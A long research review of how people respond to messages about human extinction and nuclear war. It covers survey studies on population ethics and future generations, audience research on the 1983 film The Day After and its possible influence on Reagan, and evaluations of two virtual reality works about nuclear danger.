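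Results from the utopian version suggest that few people hold a strict person-affecting view. A better future makes death a bigger loss for everyone alive today, but the 80% still lose four times as much in total as the remaining 20%. People who hold the strict view should therefore have given the same answer in the utopian version as in the control, but most of the British participants who read the utopian version found extinction uniquely bad. The 23% who did not may include some who hold the view.

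*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether people are neutral about making happy people. In one study, 157 Americans imagined a world of one million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, and then imagined adding one person. On a scale where 4 meant the world was just as good as before, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.1 on average and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.1. If everyone were neutral, the happy person would have scored 4. In a second study, 369 people thought adding a happy person improved an empty world (5.6) more than one that already held ten billion people (4.7).

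These are averages, so a minority may still be neutral. Caviola and colleagues cite a study by the economist Dean Spears about a couple deciding whether to have another child. About 15% of participants considered the child's future suffering relevant to the decision, but not the child's future happiness.

In an evaluation of *Population ethical intuitions*, Bruers (2025) praised the research but warned that framing effects are hard to avoid in such surveys and that some results seem contradictory. For example, participants gave equal weight to adding one happy person and adding one unhappy person. But they judged a whole population to be good overall only when at least about 62% of its members were happy, even though the happiness and suffering were equally intense.

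### Concern for people in the future

Much of the other research in this field measures how much people care about future people. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (Coleman and DeSteno, 2024) reports four experiments with 4,698 participants, who felt less empathy for someone suffering in the future than for someone suffering now. *Moral Future-Thinking* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of 1,652 people, who gave future generations a lower moral standing than people alive today. An earlier version of that paper (Law and Syropoulos, 2023), with 823 participants, reports that people's sense of obligation, concern and willingness to help all declined as the generations became more distant.

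Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) list several causes of this decline, including limited imagination, little affinity with distant strangers, uncertainty about the future and reluctance to put later needs before present ones. Uncertainty about whether our help would reach future people might be a reason not to help them, but failing to imagine them is not. Writing a letter to future people is one way to make them easier to imagine, and researchers included it in the 63-country test of climate messages.

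People care less about future generations than about present ones, but according to *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, most appear to value future generations' welfare for its own sake. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2023) note that agreement with longtermism, the view that future wellbeing deserves the same consideration as present wellbeing, is more widespread than the small size of the movement suggests. *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* reports that people who score highly on a questionnaire about longtermist beliefs also show more concern than others for present-day groups they do not belong to. Caring about the future therefore doesn't seem to come at the expense of people alive now.

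People can care about how future generations will live without caring whether those generations exist. A parent may worry about the climate that people will face in 2150 and not mind if fewer people are born by then. Strong support for protecting our descendants from warming therefore doesn't show that supporters would find extinction uniquely bad.

### Large death tolls

Large numbers make it even harder to feel the difference between a catastrophe and extinction. *The More Who Die, the Less We Care* (Slovic and Västfjäll, 2015) describes "psychic numbing", in which people respond strongly to one person in need but become insensitive as the number grows. It argues that this happens because large numbers do not produce the feelings that lead people to act. Paul Slovic's earlier paper on genocide, *If I look at the mass I will never act*, concluded that moral feelings are not enough to prevent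 mass murder, and that moral argument and international law have to make up for this.

Arithmetic of Compassion's *Psychic Numbing* says that feelings increase most between no deaths and one death. It adds that when killing threatens to wipe out an entire group, each further life should arguably count for more than the last, because the group's survival depends on it. Parfit's claim applies similar reasoning to humanity. But if feelings level off as the toll rises, people will feel most of the horror long before 80% of humanity has died, and the deaths of the last 20% will add little.

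Numbing cannot explain everything in the experiments by Schubert and colleagues. The control and utopian versions had identical death tolls, but the British figures differed by more than 50 percentage points. People can also remain sensitive to large numbers that describe misery. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 Americans to choose between two civilisations that would last for millions of years, one ten times the size of the other. When everyone in them was unhappy, people preferred the smaller one, and this preference grew stronger as the populations rose from thousands to billions.

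Large numbers of happy people were less persuasive. Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000 (5.1 on a scale where 4 meant no preference), but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion (3.7). The median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. Bostrom's conservative estimate that humanity's future could contain at least 10 million billion lives may therefore do little to persuade a general audience. But the civilisations differed in size, not in how long they lasted, so people who want humanity to stay small may still want it to survive for a very long time.

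### Describing deaths and describing what would be lost

A message that counts deaths gives people a reason to prevent any enormous catastrophe, including one that humanity would survive. A message about what would be lost, such as all later science, music and family life, explains why extinction might be a different kind of disaster. Communicators need the second message if they want to argue that a small risk of extinction deserves more attention than a larger risk of a catastrophe humanity would survive, but they may not need it if they only want people to take nuclear war or pandemics seriously.

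People seem receptive to the idea of loss when someone mentions it. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 Americans and 143 people in China, and 69% and 70% respectively said extinction within 100 years would be bad. This is roughly in line with the 78% in the earlier survey, though the new study did not repeat the comparison of steps. The Americans also saw a list of reasons for thinking extinction bad, and the most popular were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. The loss of progress may also matter to people who are neutral about creating happy lives but want the work of earlier generations to continue.

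Changing how people judge extinction may not change what they want governments to do. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction by itself, 63% of the Americans surveyed agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

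Two experiments failed to raise that priority. In one, researchers asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve top priority. One group first answered the same question about a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million people. This lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, perhaps because people noticed how much more was at stake. But when participants then weighed extinction against issues such as healthcare and education, on a scale from −3 to +3, this group averaged 0.64 and the other 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

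In the other experiment, with 568 Americans, one group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Their priorities were practically the same as those of people who had no lesson. The lesson did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction, from 12% to 5%. It may have made them more careful with probabilities without making them more willing to act on a small one.

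Neither experiment described the future that extinction would destroy, so a message about loss might still work better. The utopian version worked best, but the message would have to be honest, and nobody can promise a future without war or sadness. Reminding people only that survivors might recover and that the dead would not still roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

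## The Day After: a television film about nuclear war

The television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States, on 20 November 1983. Estimates of its American audience range from just over 80 million to about 100 million. Campaigners for and against nuclear weapons expected it to turn viewers against the arms race. Psychologists and pollsters found that it upset viewers and made them think about nuclear war, but hardly changed their opinions on arms policy. Some writers believe it changed President Ronald Reagan's mind, which is much harder to test.

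### Ordinary people, no culprit and no rescue

Brandon Stoddard, an ABC executive, had the idea for the film after seeing a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how he wanted to show what a nuclear war would do to ordinary Americans, rather than to a president in a bunker. The film takes place around Lawrence, Kansas, and Kansas City, Missouri, in a region with many missile silos. Its main characters, none of whom expresses a political opinion, include a doctor, a farming family preparing for a wedding, and an airman who leaves his post to look for his wife.

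The film does not make clear who started the war. The Department of Defense wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union, and the film-makers turned down its help rather than agree. They also dropped a reference to the Pershing missiles that the United States was about to deploy in West Germany. Overpeck points out that they had commercial reasons to avoid politics too, because ABC was worried about losing advertisers.

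Nobody comes to save the characters. Farmers scoff when the government tells them to scrape several inches of radioactive soil off their fields. Squatters kill the farmer, his daughter dies of radiation sickness, and in the last scene the dying doctor weeps in the ruins of his home. Some officials had been telling the public something very different. Thomas Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defence, had said that everyone would survive if there were enough shovels to dig shelters.

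Entman thought a frame could do four things, and the film did only one of them thoroughly, defining the problem. It left out the cause and the remedy, and blamed neither side. But its makers were not neutral. The screenwriter, Edward Hume, listed only sources that favoured disarmament or stressed how destructive a nuclear war would be. The director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions to call Reagan a liar.

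Immediately after the film, ABC broadcast *Viewpoint*, a 90-minute live discussion. Secretary of State George Shultz spoke first and said preventing nuclear war was already American policy. The panel included the astronomer Carl Sagan, the conservative writer William F. Buckley and the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, who called the film simple-minded. They disagreed about what to do. Because viewers could watch the discussion right after the film, studies of the film's effect may have partly measured the effect of the discussion.

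Studies of the film's effects may also have measured the effects of weeks of publicity. Anti-nuclear groups obtained copies in advance and organised viewing parties, while the evangelist Jerry Falwell demanded airtime for opposing views. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) reports that the National Education Association issued its first ever "parent advisory", urging parents not to let children watch alone. Millions of people who never saw the film must have heard about it.

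### Surveys before and after the broadcast

*Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports a national telephone survey conducted on the evening of the broadcast, with 510 interviews before the film and 418 after it. Support for a mutual nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop building up their arsenals, did not change. Neither did opposition to unilateral disarmament or opinions about how likely and how severe a nuclear war would be. Controlling for age, education, sex and party did not change these results. With samples of this size, however, the survey could easily have missed a shift of a few percentage points.

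One answer did change, to the question of whether Reagan or Walter Mondale, a Democratic presidential candidate, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. The share who refused to name either rose from 47% to 58%, which helped Reagan's image. The journal version of the study, *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, in which people support their leader when they feel the country is under threat. The rise is too large to be due to chance. But people can refuse to link Reagan with nuclear war without supporting his policies, and some of those interviewed late in the evening may just have heard Shultz defend him.

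Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more salient to respondents. They rated their chance of surviving one lower and had less desire to survive. They were also less confident that their own political actions could help prevent a war. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak thought that polls about government policy had given the false impression that the film had little effect.

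A much smaller study suggests that the immediate distress faded quickly. In *War of the Worlds Revisited*, Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987) gave 37 viewers a standard anxiety questionnaire just before and just after the film, and their average score rose from 40.9 to 54.7. Three days later, 19 of them completed it again, and their scores had returned to about their starting level. The 18 who didn't reply may have felt worse or lost interest. The initial increase was also not unusual for an unpleasant film. In an earlier experiment, men's scores rose by 14 points after a film about accidents in a woodworking shop, compared with 11 points for the men who watched *The Day After*.

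Two studies also compared students who watched the film with students who did not. Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, gave 370 students the same questionnaire eight days before the film and ten days after it. To reduce demand effects, they did not reveal the study's purpose and waited until the end to ask who had seen the film. Viewers became more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects, but their attitudes to arms control did not change significantly.

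In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) expected the film to weaken viewers' intention to stop nuclear war, because it frightened them without offering a clear way to remove the threat. Steyaert tested 63 undergraduates before and after the broadcast and gave questionnaires to 316 students who had not seen it. Viewers came to feel more negative about nuclear weapons. Non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare, which most other studies did not find.

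| Study | Who answered | When | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 510 people before, 418 after | Same evening | No change on arms policy; fewer linked either candidate with nuclear war |
| Schofield and Pavelchak | Households | Two weeks before, then afterwards | Less efficacy and desire to survive; more intention to act |
| Nelson and Slem | 370 students | 8 days before, 10 days after | Only viewers became significantly more anxious; no change on arms control |
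| Steyaert | 63 students tested twice, plus 316 non-viewers | Before and after | Viewers more negative about nuclear weapons; non-viewers more favourable to nuclear war |
| Daniel and colleagues | 37 viewers | Just before and after; 19 again after three days | Anxiety rose by about 14 points, then returned to normal |

### Why fear rose but policy opinions stayed the same

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. A film can leave someone more frightened of nuclear war without changing their view of how to prevent it.

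The evidence on policy is the most consistent. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed dozens of studies of the film and cited more than a dozen reports that found no effect on nuclear policy preferences. These reports used national, local and classroom samples, and tested people minutes to months after the broadcast. Many were unpublished conference papers, but they are unlikely to have all missed a large change.

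One reason *The Day After* did little to increase support for a mutual nuclear freeze is that about 77% of Americans already supported one, leaving little room for an increase. The film also did little to address the disagreement between supporters and opponents of a nuclear build-up, since both sides already thought nuclear war would be terrible. Nelson and Slem found that students' attitudes to arms control were related to their beliefs about Soviet intentions and about whether the United States needed nuclear superiority. The film showed radiation sickness in Kansas, which gave students no reason to change those beliefs.

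Two families interviewed on the *NewsHour*, a public television news programme, both thought the film opposed nuclear deterrence, and both kept the opinion they had started with. Overpeck reports that the Levys, who supported deterrence, called the film propaganda meant to make Americans disarm. The Bartons, who wanted a nuclear freeze, called it a slap in the face for complacent people.

Viewers' expectations of nuclear war changed more. In the studies Fiske reviewed, they became more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and the chance of rebuilding the country. Young and politically inexperienced people were especially likely to say they had learned a lot. But about 70% of Americans already rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s.

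People felt less able to prevent a war but were more willing to try, which is harder to explain. Under Witte's theory, we would expect frightened people who doubt they can reduce a threat to avoid the subject. Stating an intention takes little effort, and people may have done so because they were upset or because an interviewer had asked them about it twice. The averages may also hide differences between people, with some losing hope while others decided to join a group.

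Powell draws on a study of American high-school students that distinguished "nuclear concern", which meant worrying often about nuclear war, from "nuclear despair", which meant expecting annihilation and doubting that humanity would survive. Concerned students tended to take an interest in politics, while despairing students tended to withdraw from it. Because concern and despair were uncorrelated, the film could have increased both, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

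Fiske's explanation is that salience strengthens whatever reaction people already have, so the film would have pushed people inclined to act a little closer to acting without converting anyone else. She agreed with most of Schofield and Pavelchak's findings but saw essentially no effect on political efficacy in the research as a whole. The drop in efficacy that Schofield and Pavelchak reported is therefore less certain than the increase in salience.

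Viewers took only modest action after the film. Some called a free anti-nuclear telephone number or contacted campaign groups, mainly to ask for information. The White House received so many calls that its operators needed a day to count them, but ABC reported only about 1,000 calls, mostly in favour of the film. The hotlines set up for distressed viewers received few calls. Crossen and colleagues examined communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not mobilised a new movement.

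### People who changed without watching

Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the changes among non-viewers as well as viewers, which they took as a sign that the controversy around the film had contributed to its impact. Fiske came to a similar conclusion about the salience of nuclear war, because both viewers and non-viewers reported thinking about it more. This increase faded after several weeks. People also thought about nuclear war more if they had read newspaper articles about it or discussed it with others.

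This makes non-viewers a poor comparison group. Suppose worry rises by 10 points among viewers and 6 points among non-viewers. The usual subtraction gives an effect of 4 points for watching the film. If publicity about the film caused the 6-point rise among non-viewers, the whole media event had an effect of 10 points on viewers. If unrelated news caused that rise, such as the arrival of American missiles in Europe, 4 points is the better estimate. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from a survey of viewers and non-viewers alone.

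The timing of the first interview matters for the same reason. Adams's survey began on the evening of the broadcast, after weeks of publicity, so it could measure only what the film and the discussion added. Schofield and Pavelchak started two weeks earlier, so they could also measure some of the publicity's effect. This may partly explain why they found a change in how likely people thought nuclear war was and Adams did not. Even their first interviews came too late to capture the effect of the magazine articles published in October.

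Not every study found that non-viewers changed. In Nelson and Slem's study, only the students who had watched became significantly more anxious. This suggests that seeing the film had some emotional effect beyond that of the publicity, although there may have been a smaller rise among the other students, and students may have followed the news less closely than the households did. In another case, non-viewers surprisingly became more favourable to nuclear war. Steyaert speculates that the coverage made them think about the subject, but that their thoughts were less negative without the film's images.

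Powell points out that in surveys, Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film appeared. Publicity therefore did not necessarily make people think a war was closer.

### Did the film change Reagan's mind?

President Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, he called it "very effective" and said it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy.

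On 18 November Reagan wrote that the film was "anti-nuke" propaganda, but that his administration would "take it over" and say it showed why they must carry on as before. Shultz's appearance on ABC two days later was part of that plan.

David Craig, a television producer who teaches at the University of Southern California, makes the best-known case for the film's influence. He summarised the argument of his book, subtitled *How The Day After Helped End the Cold War*, in an article also called *The Day After*. Craig (2023) argues that Reagan privately wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and that the film and the crises of autumn 1983 led him to reverse his rhetoric and policy. By early 1984 Reagan was giving conciliatory speeches and looking for ways to talk to Moscow. Craig quotes Reagan's line about being depressed, but not his sentence about deterrence.

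Craig's claim is about the president rather than the public. He told GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, that the film caused only a "nominal shift" in public opinion, which already strongly favoured nuclear disarmament. The surveys therefore don't refute him, but they make it unlikely that the film worked by turning voters against Reagan, since opinion on arms policy did not change and fewer people singled out either candidate as likely to preside over a nuclear war.

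Craig builds on work by the political scientist Beth Fischer, who argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that US policy towards the Soviet Union changed completely within ten weeks. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* summarises her argument. On 31 October 1983 a senior official called the Soviet Union the greatest threat to world security. On 16 January 1984 Reagan said the greatest threat was nuclear war itself, and spoke of the two countries' "common interests". Fischer considered whether the coming election or Reagan's advisers could explain the change, and concluded that he had changed his own mind.

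Even in her account, the film was only one of several shocks. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. In November the Soviet Union raised the alert level of some of its forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. On 18 November Reagan attended a Pentagon briefing on plans for nuclear war, which he described in his diary as "a most sobering experience". Craig quotes him as saying that the events in the briefing resembled those in the film, which is some evidence that he still had the film in mind. But historians have no good way to separate the film's effect from those of the other events.

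Craig writes that the NATO exercise brought the world close to war, but Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, uses archives from the Soviet side to argue that this is a myth. Even if the danger was not real, it could still have frightened Reagan. According to the National Security Archive, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that the Soviet reaction to the exercise was on the president's mind that month. In the same diary entry in which he dismissed the film as propaganda, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to reassure them, though he did not connect this with the film.

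Others doubt that there was a reversal. *Reagan's Plan* treats the January speech as a change of tactics that Reagan had been considering for years, from rebuilding American military strength to negotiating. He said in the speech that the rebuilding had made the country safer. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* describes how he met the Soviet ambassador for two hours in February 1983 and told Shultz in March to go ahead with efforts to improve relations. Both happened months before he saw the film, so it cannot have started his interest in talks, though that interest could still have grown in the autumn.

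Reagan's actions after the broadcast also give little support to the claim that the film helped end the Cold War. The United States went ahead and placed new missiles in Europe, and Overpeck notes that it did not return to arms talks with the Soviet Union for more than a year. He concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable impact on Reagan's foreign policy. The film probably deepened Reagan's existing fear of nuclear war, which may have mattered later when he negotiated with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. But the claim also requires evidence that this added fear changed Reagan's decisions, and that those decisions changed what the Soviet Union did.

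Reagan's memoirs suggest that the film affected policy, though not in the way anti-nuclear campaigners had hoped. In Overpeck's summary, the film showed Reagan that nobody could win a nuclear war. When he learned that some people in the American and Soviet armed forces thought otherwise, he ordered faster research into the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned shield against nuclear missiles.

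## Two virtual reality experiences of nuclear danger

*On the Morning You Wake (to the End of the World)* (2022) is a virtual reality (VR) documentary in which the visitor witnesses the morning when people in Hawaii thought a missile was about to hit them. People who saw it in a headset reported stronger feelings than people who watched it on a tablet, but they were not clearly more willing to act on nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Biscuit*, the visitor plays the US president and has 15 minutes to respond to a reported Russian attack. Most participants launched a nuclear strike, and the list of options they were given probably contributed to that choice.

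Dozens of studies followed *The Day After* within three years. By comparison, *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, a review of research since the end of the Cold War, found only 256 suitable articles on the whole subject. The evidence on these two VR works comes mostly from their creators and the creators' collaborators.

### A witness to a false alarm

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's Emergency Management Agency texted 1.4 million people a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, telling them to take shelter and that this was not a drill. People spent 38 minutes looking for shelter and wondering whether they would die, according to Meta's *VR for Good Documentary 'On The Morning You Wake' Brings Nuclear Awareness*.

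The documentary recreates that morning through the voices of people who lived through it. The visitor sits in a chair wearing a headset and headphones and can look around but cannot change what happens. The synopsis published by NYU lists questions people in Hawaii faced, such as where to shelter, what would be left of their communities and how to explain nuclear weapons to their children. Cynthia Lazaroff, who lives on Kauai, stated the lesson the makers wanted visitors to take away: "The alert was false, but the nuclear threat is real" (quoted in GamesBeat's *On the morning you woke up to the end of the world*).

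Like *The Day After*, the work presents nuclear war from the viewpoint of ordinary people rather than leaders. But it is about a real event, and its makers were open about their politics. Researchers at Princeton University had the idea and in 2017 took it to Games for Change, a non-profit that uses games and immersive media for social causes. They wanted to inspire people to help shape nuclear weapons policy.

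*Deepening Engagement and Learning Impact through Virtual Reality Activations* (Plass, Homer and colleagues, 2023) describes what visitors did before and after putting on the headset. They first filled in a tablet survey about how they felt, what they knew about nuclear weapons and whether they had used VR before. The survey also included a content warning. Afterwards, they answered a second survey about what they had felt and learned, what they would have done in Hawaii and whether they were ready to act. It recommended organisations that matched their interests, and they could text themselves the name of one. At some venues, visitors could also write an answer to a question on a card and tie it to a shared mural.

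Visitors therefore left with an action they could take, which *The Day After* did not give its viewers. Witte's theory of fear appeals would support this approach, though people may doubt that contacting a campaign group makes nuclear war less likely.

Two museums showed the work for about a month each in 2022. The Nobel Peace Center in Oslo had 16 headsets and showed only the first chapter, next to a timeline of nuclear proliferation and disarmament. The Museum of the Moving Image in New York sold separate tickets for all three chapters, which last 45 minutes. Each museum drew between 400 and 500 viewers. Where visitors could choose, they picked the short version, which lasts 15 to 20 minutes, in 71% of bookings at museums and 78% at free public venues.

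### What visitors said they had learned

More than 4,300 people filled in some version of the surveys, but Plass and colleagues rewrote the questions for research at only a few venues. At those venues, 1,804 people completed the entry survey and 1,297 completed the exit survey. Most had come out of curiosity or because they were already at the venue, and only a handful gave activism or learning as their reason. Their answers are therefore a better guide to public reactions than those of campaigners would have been.

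At each type of venue, between 63% and 66% of visitors gave a high or very high rating when asked whether they had learned something new. Between 61% and 67% said they were likely to look for more information. According to Games for Change's *Impact Report*, 72% of visitors at public venues, 77% at private events and 78% in museums intended to take further action.

These are visitors' ratings of their own learning, and nobody tested what they knew. A visitor could feel well informed without being able to say what caused the false alert or who can order a launch. Visitors who enjoyed VR more also tended to say they had learned more. The correlation was 0.43, so enjoyment accounted for about 18% of the variation in self-rated learning. Enjoyment may help people learn, or people in a good mood may rate everything highly. Games for Change concluded that intense and positive emotions in VR "had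 a direct impact" on learning outcomes, but these surveys can't show that.

The figures on action come from a leading question. The exit survey asked what type of action visitors felt ready to take, which assumes they were ready to take some. The campaign team wrote the surveys with Ray Acheson, the director of disarmament at a women's peace organisation, and regarded the research as an extension of the story. That is sensible for a campaign, but visitors may have given the answers they thought were wanted (demand effects), because the people questioning them had just shown them an emotional film.

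Of the 1,804 visitors who completed the entry survey, 1,297 also completed the exit survey. Some of the others were in a hurry, and some forgot to press the submit button. In the exit survey, 75% said they intended to act, which would be about 973 people if everyone who finished answered that question. If none of the missing visitors intended to act, the share would fall to 54% of those who started. The true figure is probably between the two, and it still describes intentions that people reported within minutes of the experience.

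### Headset against tablet

Any of these reactions could have come from the story rather than from VR. To separate the two, Plass and colleagues showed the same documentary to some visitors in a headset and to others on a tablet. The 171 participants came from venues in Arizona, Oregon, California and Florida.

| Outcome | Headset | Tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Felt inspired | 41.0% | 22.7% |
| Felt energised | 20.5% | 5.7% |
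| Gave a phone number | 37% | 31% |
| Average time spent | 28 minutes | 30 minutes |

Plass and colleagues don't give the size of each group, but the percentages fit 83 people with headsets and 88 with tablets. If those sizes are right, 34 headset users felt inspired, compared with 20 tablet users, and 17 felt energised, compared with 5.

The headset group also felt more immersed and reported a larger rise in the intensity of their emotions. Plass and colleagues put the second difference at 1.21 standard deviations, which would be very large, but with groups of this size their own test result implies a difference closer to 0.5. A moderate effect like that is more believable for a change of screen.

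The study did not assign visitors to headsets or tablets at random. On some dates a venue offered only headsets, and on others only tablets, so anything unusual about a particular day could look like an effect of the headset. For example, a Saturday festival crowd may be easier to inspire than visitors on a wet Tuesday. The statistical tests also seem to treat the 171 people as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are, because there were presumably far fewer separate days.

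Even if the headset did cause the difference, the reason may be novelty rather than immersion in the story. Some people had rarely or never used VR, and trying a new gadget can be energising whatever it shows. The survey also covered other emotions, and the more it covered, the more likely one or two were to differ by chance.

People in headsets felt no more connected to the Hawaiians in the documentary than people with tablets did, although supporters of VR often say that it creates empathy. They were also no more likely to say they would look for further information. The study's closest measure of action was whether people gave a phone number, and the 6-point gap between the groups could easily be chance. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the headset might have had a useful effect on action that the study was too small to detect.

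Most participants already disliked nuclear weapons, and their opinions hardened after they watched the documentary. But the study had no comparison group that didn't watch it, so the change could be due to the story, the questions or a wish to agree with the organisers.

Meta, which makes the Quest 2 headset used in the study, paid for the research. Two of its four authors, Michaela Ternasky-Holland and Erinn Budd, had produced the screenings. The other two are university professors who specialise in learning. These interests are a reason for caution, especially about claims that VR improves learning. But the paper also reports several results inconvenient for a headset manufacturer, including no difference in phone numbers or social connection.

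The study therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that a headset can make a documentary about nuclear danger feel more intense and more uplifting than a tablet does. Visitors can feel inspired without understanding the danger, and inspiration may not be the right response to it. They might have been inspired by the courage of the people in Hawaii, the call to action or the technology.

Plass and colleagues report no follow-up in the weeks or months afterwards. They had hundreds of surveys, some phone numbers and an automatic system for texting people the names of organisations. They could have asked a sample of visitors a month later whether they had contacted any of those organisations.

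### Fifteen minutes as president

*The Nuclear Biscuit* is named after the small card with the president's launch codes. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH), designed it after interviewing former officials. They worked with Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security and with Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons.

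Borger (2021) describes playing it in detail in *15 minutes to save the world*. The president is sitting in the Oval Office. A muted television shows a report on Russian troop movements, and the national security adviser is running late. A siren goes off, and a silent military officer leads the president to a hidden lift and down to an underground situation room, where no advisers are waiting.

A voice then reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles launched from Russia, most likely aimed at America's missile silos. The voice puts the expected death toll at 2 million Americans. Meanwhile, a Secret Service officer talks about evacuating by helicopter. The siren keeps going until the president thinks to have it turned off, which took Borger several minutes.

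A general appears on a screen and points to a countdown clock. If the president doesn't decide before it reaches zero, the general says, the country will lose all its land-based missiles. The officer opens a briefcase and lays out three options:

- A limited strike on Russian missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases would kill 5 to 15 million people.
- A full-scale strike on Russia's nuclear forces would kill 10 to 25 million.
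- A strike that also hits Russia's leaders and the industries that sustain its war effort would kill 30 to 45 million.

The president can ask questions, but the answers don't settle much. Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning and learned that nobody could be sure. The national security adviser, who had joined by then, remembered a recent report that the early-warning network had repelled a cyberattack. Another aide asked how the president could face the country after failing to respond. Borger rejected all three options and ordered a strike on Russia's remaining weapons only once missiles had landed. The simulation ended with the officer showing the launch codes and left the outcome open.

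The scenario dramatises a policy called launch on warning. IFSH explains that intercontinental missiles reach their targets in around 30 minutes, so a president who wants to use the land-based missiles has to fire them before the incoming ones land. If the warning is false, the president has started a nuclear war by mistake. If the president waits, the United States would lose those missiles but still have others on submarines. Meeting the general's deadline would therefore let the president use the land-based missiles before they are destroyed, but it would not save the 2 million Americans.

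This experience frames nuclear danger as much as *On the Morning You Wake* does. The designers chose a scenario that makes one aspect of American policy look unworkable. *Virtual Reality and Nuclear Crisis Decision Making*, Weiner's outline of a talk on the project's design, refers to critics who consider land-based missiles especially dangerous for this reason. The frame also includes a remedy, since a country without such missiles would not face this deadline.

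### How many people launched

Weiner and Kütt collected data in late 2021 from Princeton students and people who worked on policy in Washington. In *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis*, Weiner (2024) describes the research as one experiment and two controlled observations. She concludes that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally in a nuclear crisis. Her summary omits what the experiment varied and how many participants launched.

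Other accounts give conflicting figures. One puts the launch rate at about 90% of 79 participants, which would be about 71 people. *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's notes from a podcast interview with Weiner, puts it at two thirds, which would be about 53 people if the total was the same. The higher figure is closer to what Kütt told Borger at the time, that most people had picked an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond".

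The accounts may cover different groups of participants or different versions of the simulation, since Riles mentions seven minutes to decide rather than fifteen. The accounts may also count launches differently. Borger ordered a nuclear strike, but only if the attack proved real, which is much safer than firing on a warning that might be false. Counting his order as a launch would give a higher figure and hide the distinction that matters most for accidental war.

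In *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews held afterwards, which other researchers can now examine. Until somebody publishes a full analysis, the safest reading is that a clear majority of participants launched.

Even a 90% launch rate would not show that VR made people more willing to launch, because that would require comparing them with participants who faced the same crisis on paper or on an ordinary screen. People also endorse nuclear strikes in calm conditions. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a 2017 survey in which Americans imagined a war with Iran. About 56% approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians to save 20,000 American troops, and 48% approved when the strike would kill 2 million.

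The participants were also not presidents, and they knew nobody would die. Some may have launched because that seemed to be the point of the exercise, or to see what would happen. Weiner told Borger she thought some people picked an option "just because they want to be over". A real president might feel the same urge but would have far stronger reasons to resist it.

### Did the menu produce the launches?

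Each of the three sheets of paper in the briefcase described a nuclear strike. Participants could refuse, as Borger did, but they had to think of refusing themselves while a siren sounded in the background and a general told them to hurry.

In a separate survey experiment described in Scientific American, Weiner tested whether this matters. Some people could choose only between nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others also had a "don't launch" option. More people declined to launch when that option was listed, and the additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente similarly write in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that many people choose not to launch when they see that option, but most retaliate when they don't see it.

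This could distort the launch rate. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people would rather not launch. If the menu contains only strikes, 20 of them might settle for the smallest one and 10 might refuse. The launch rate would be 90%, although only 70% of people preferred a strike.

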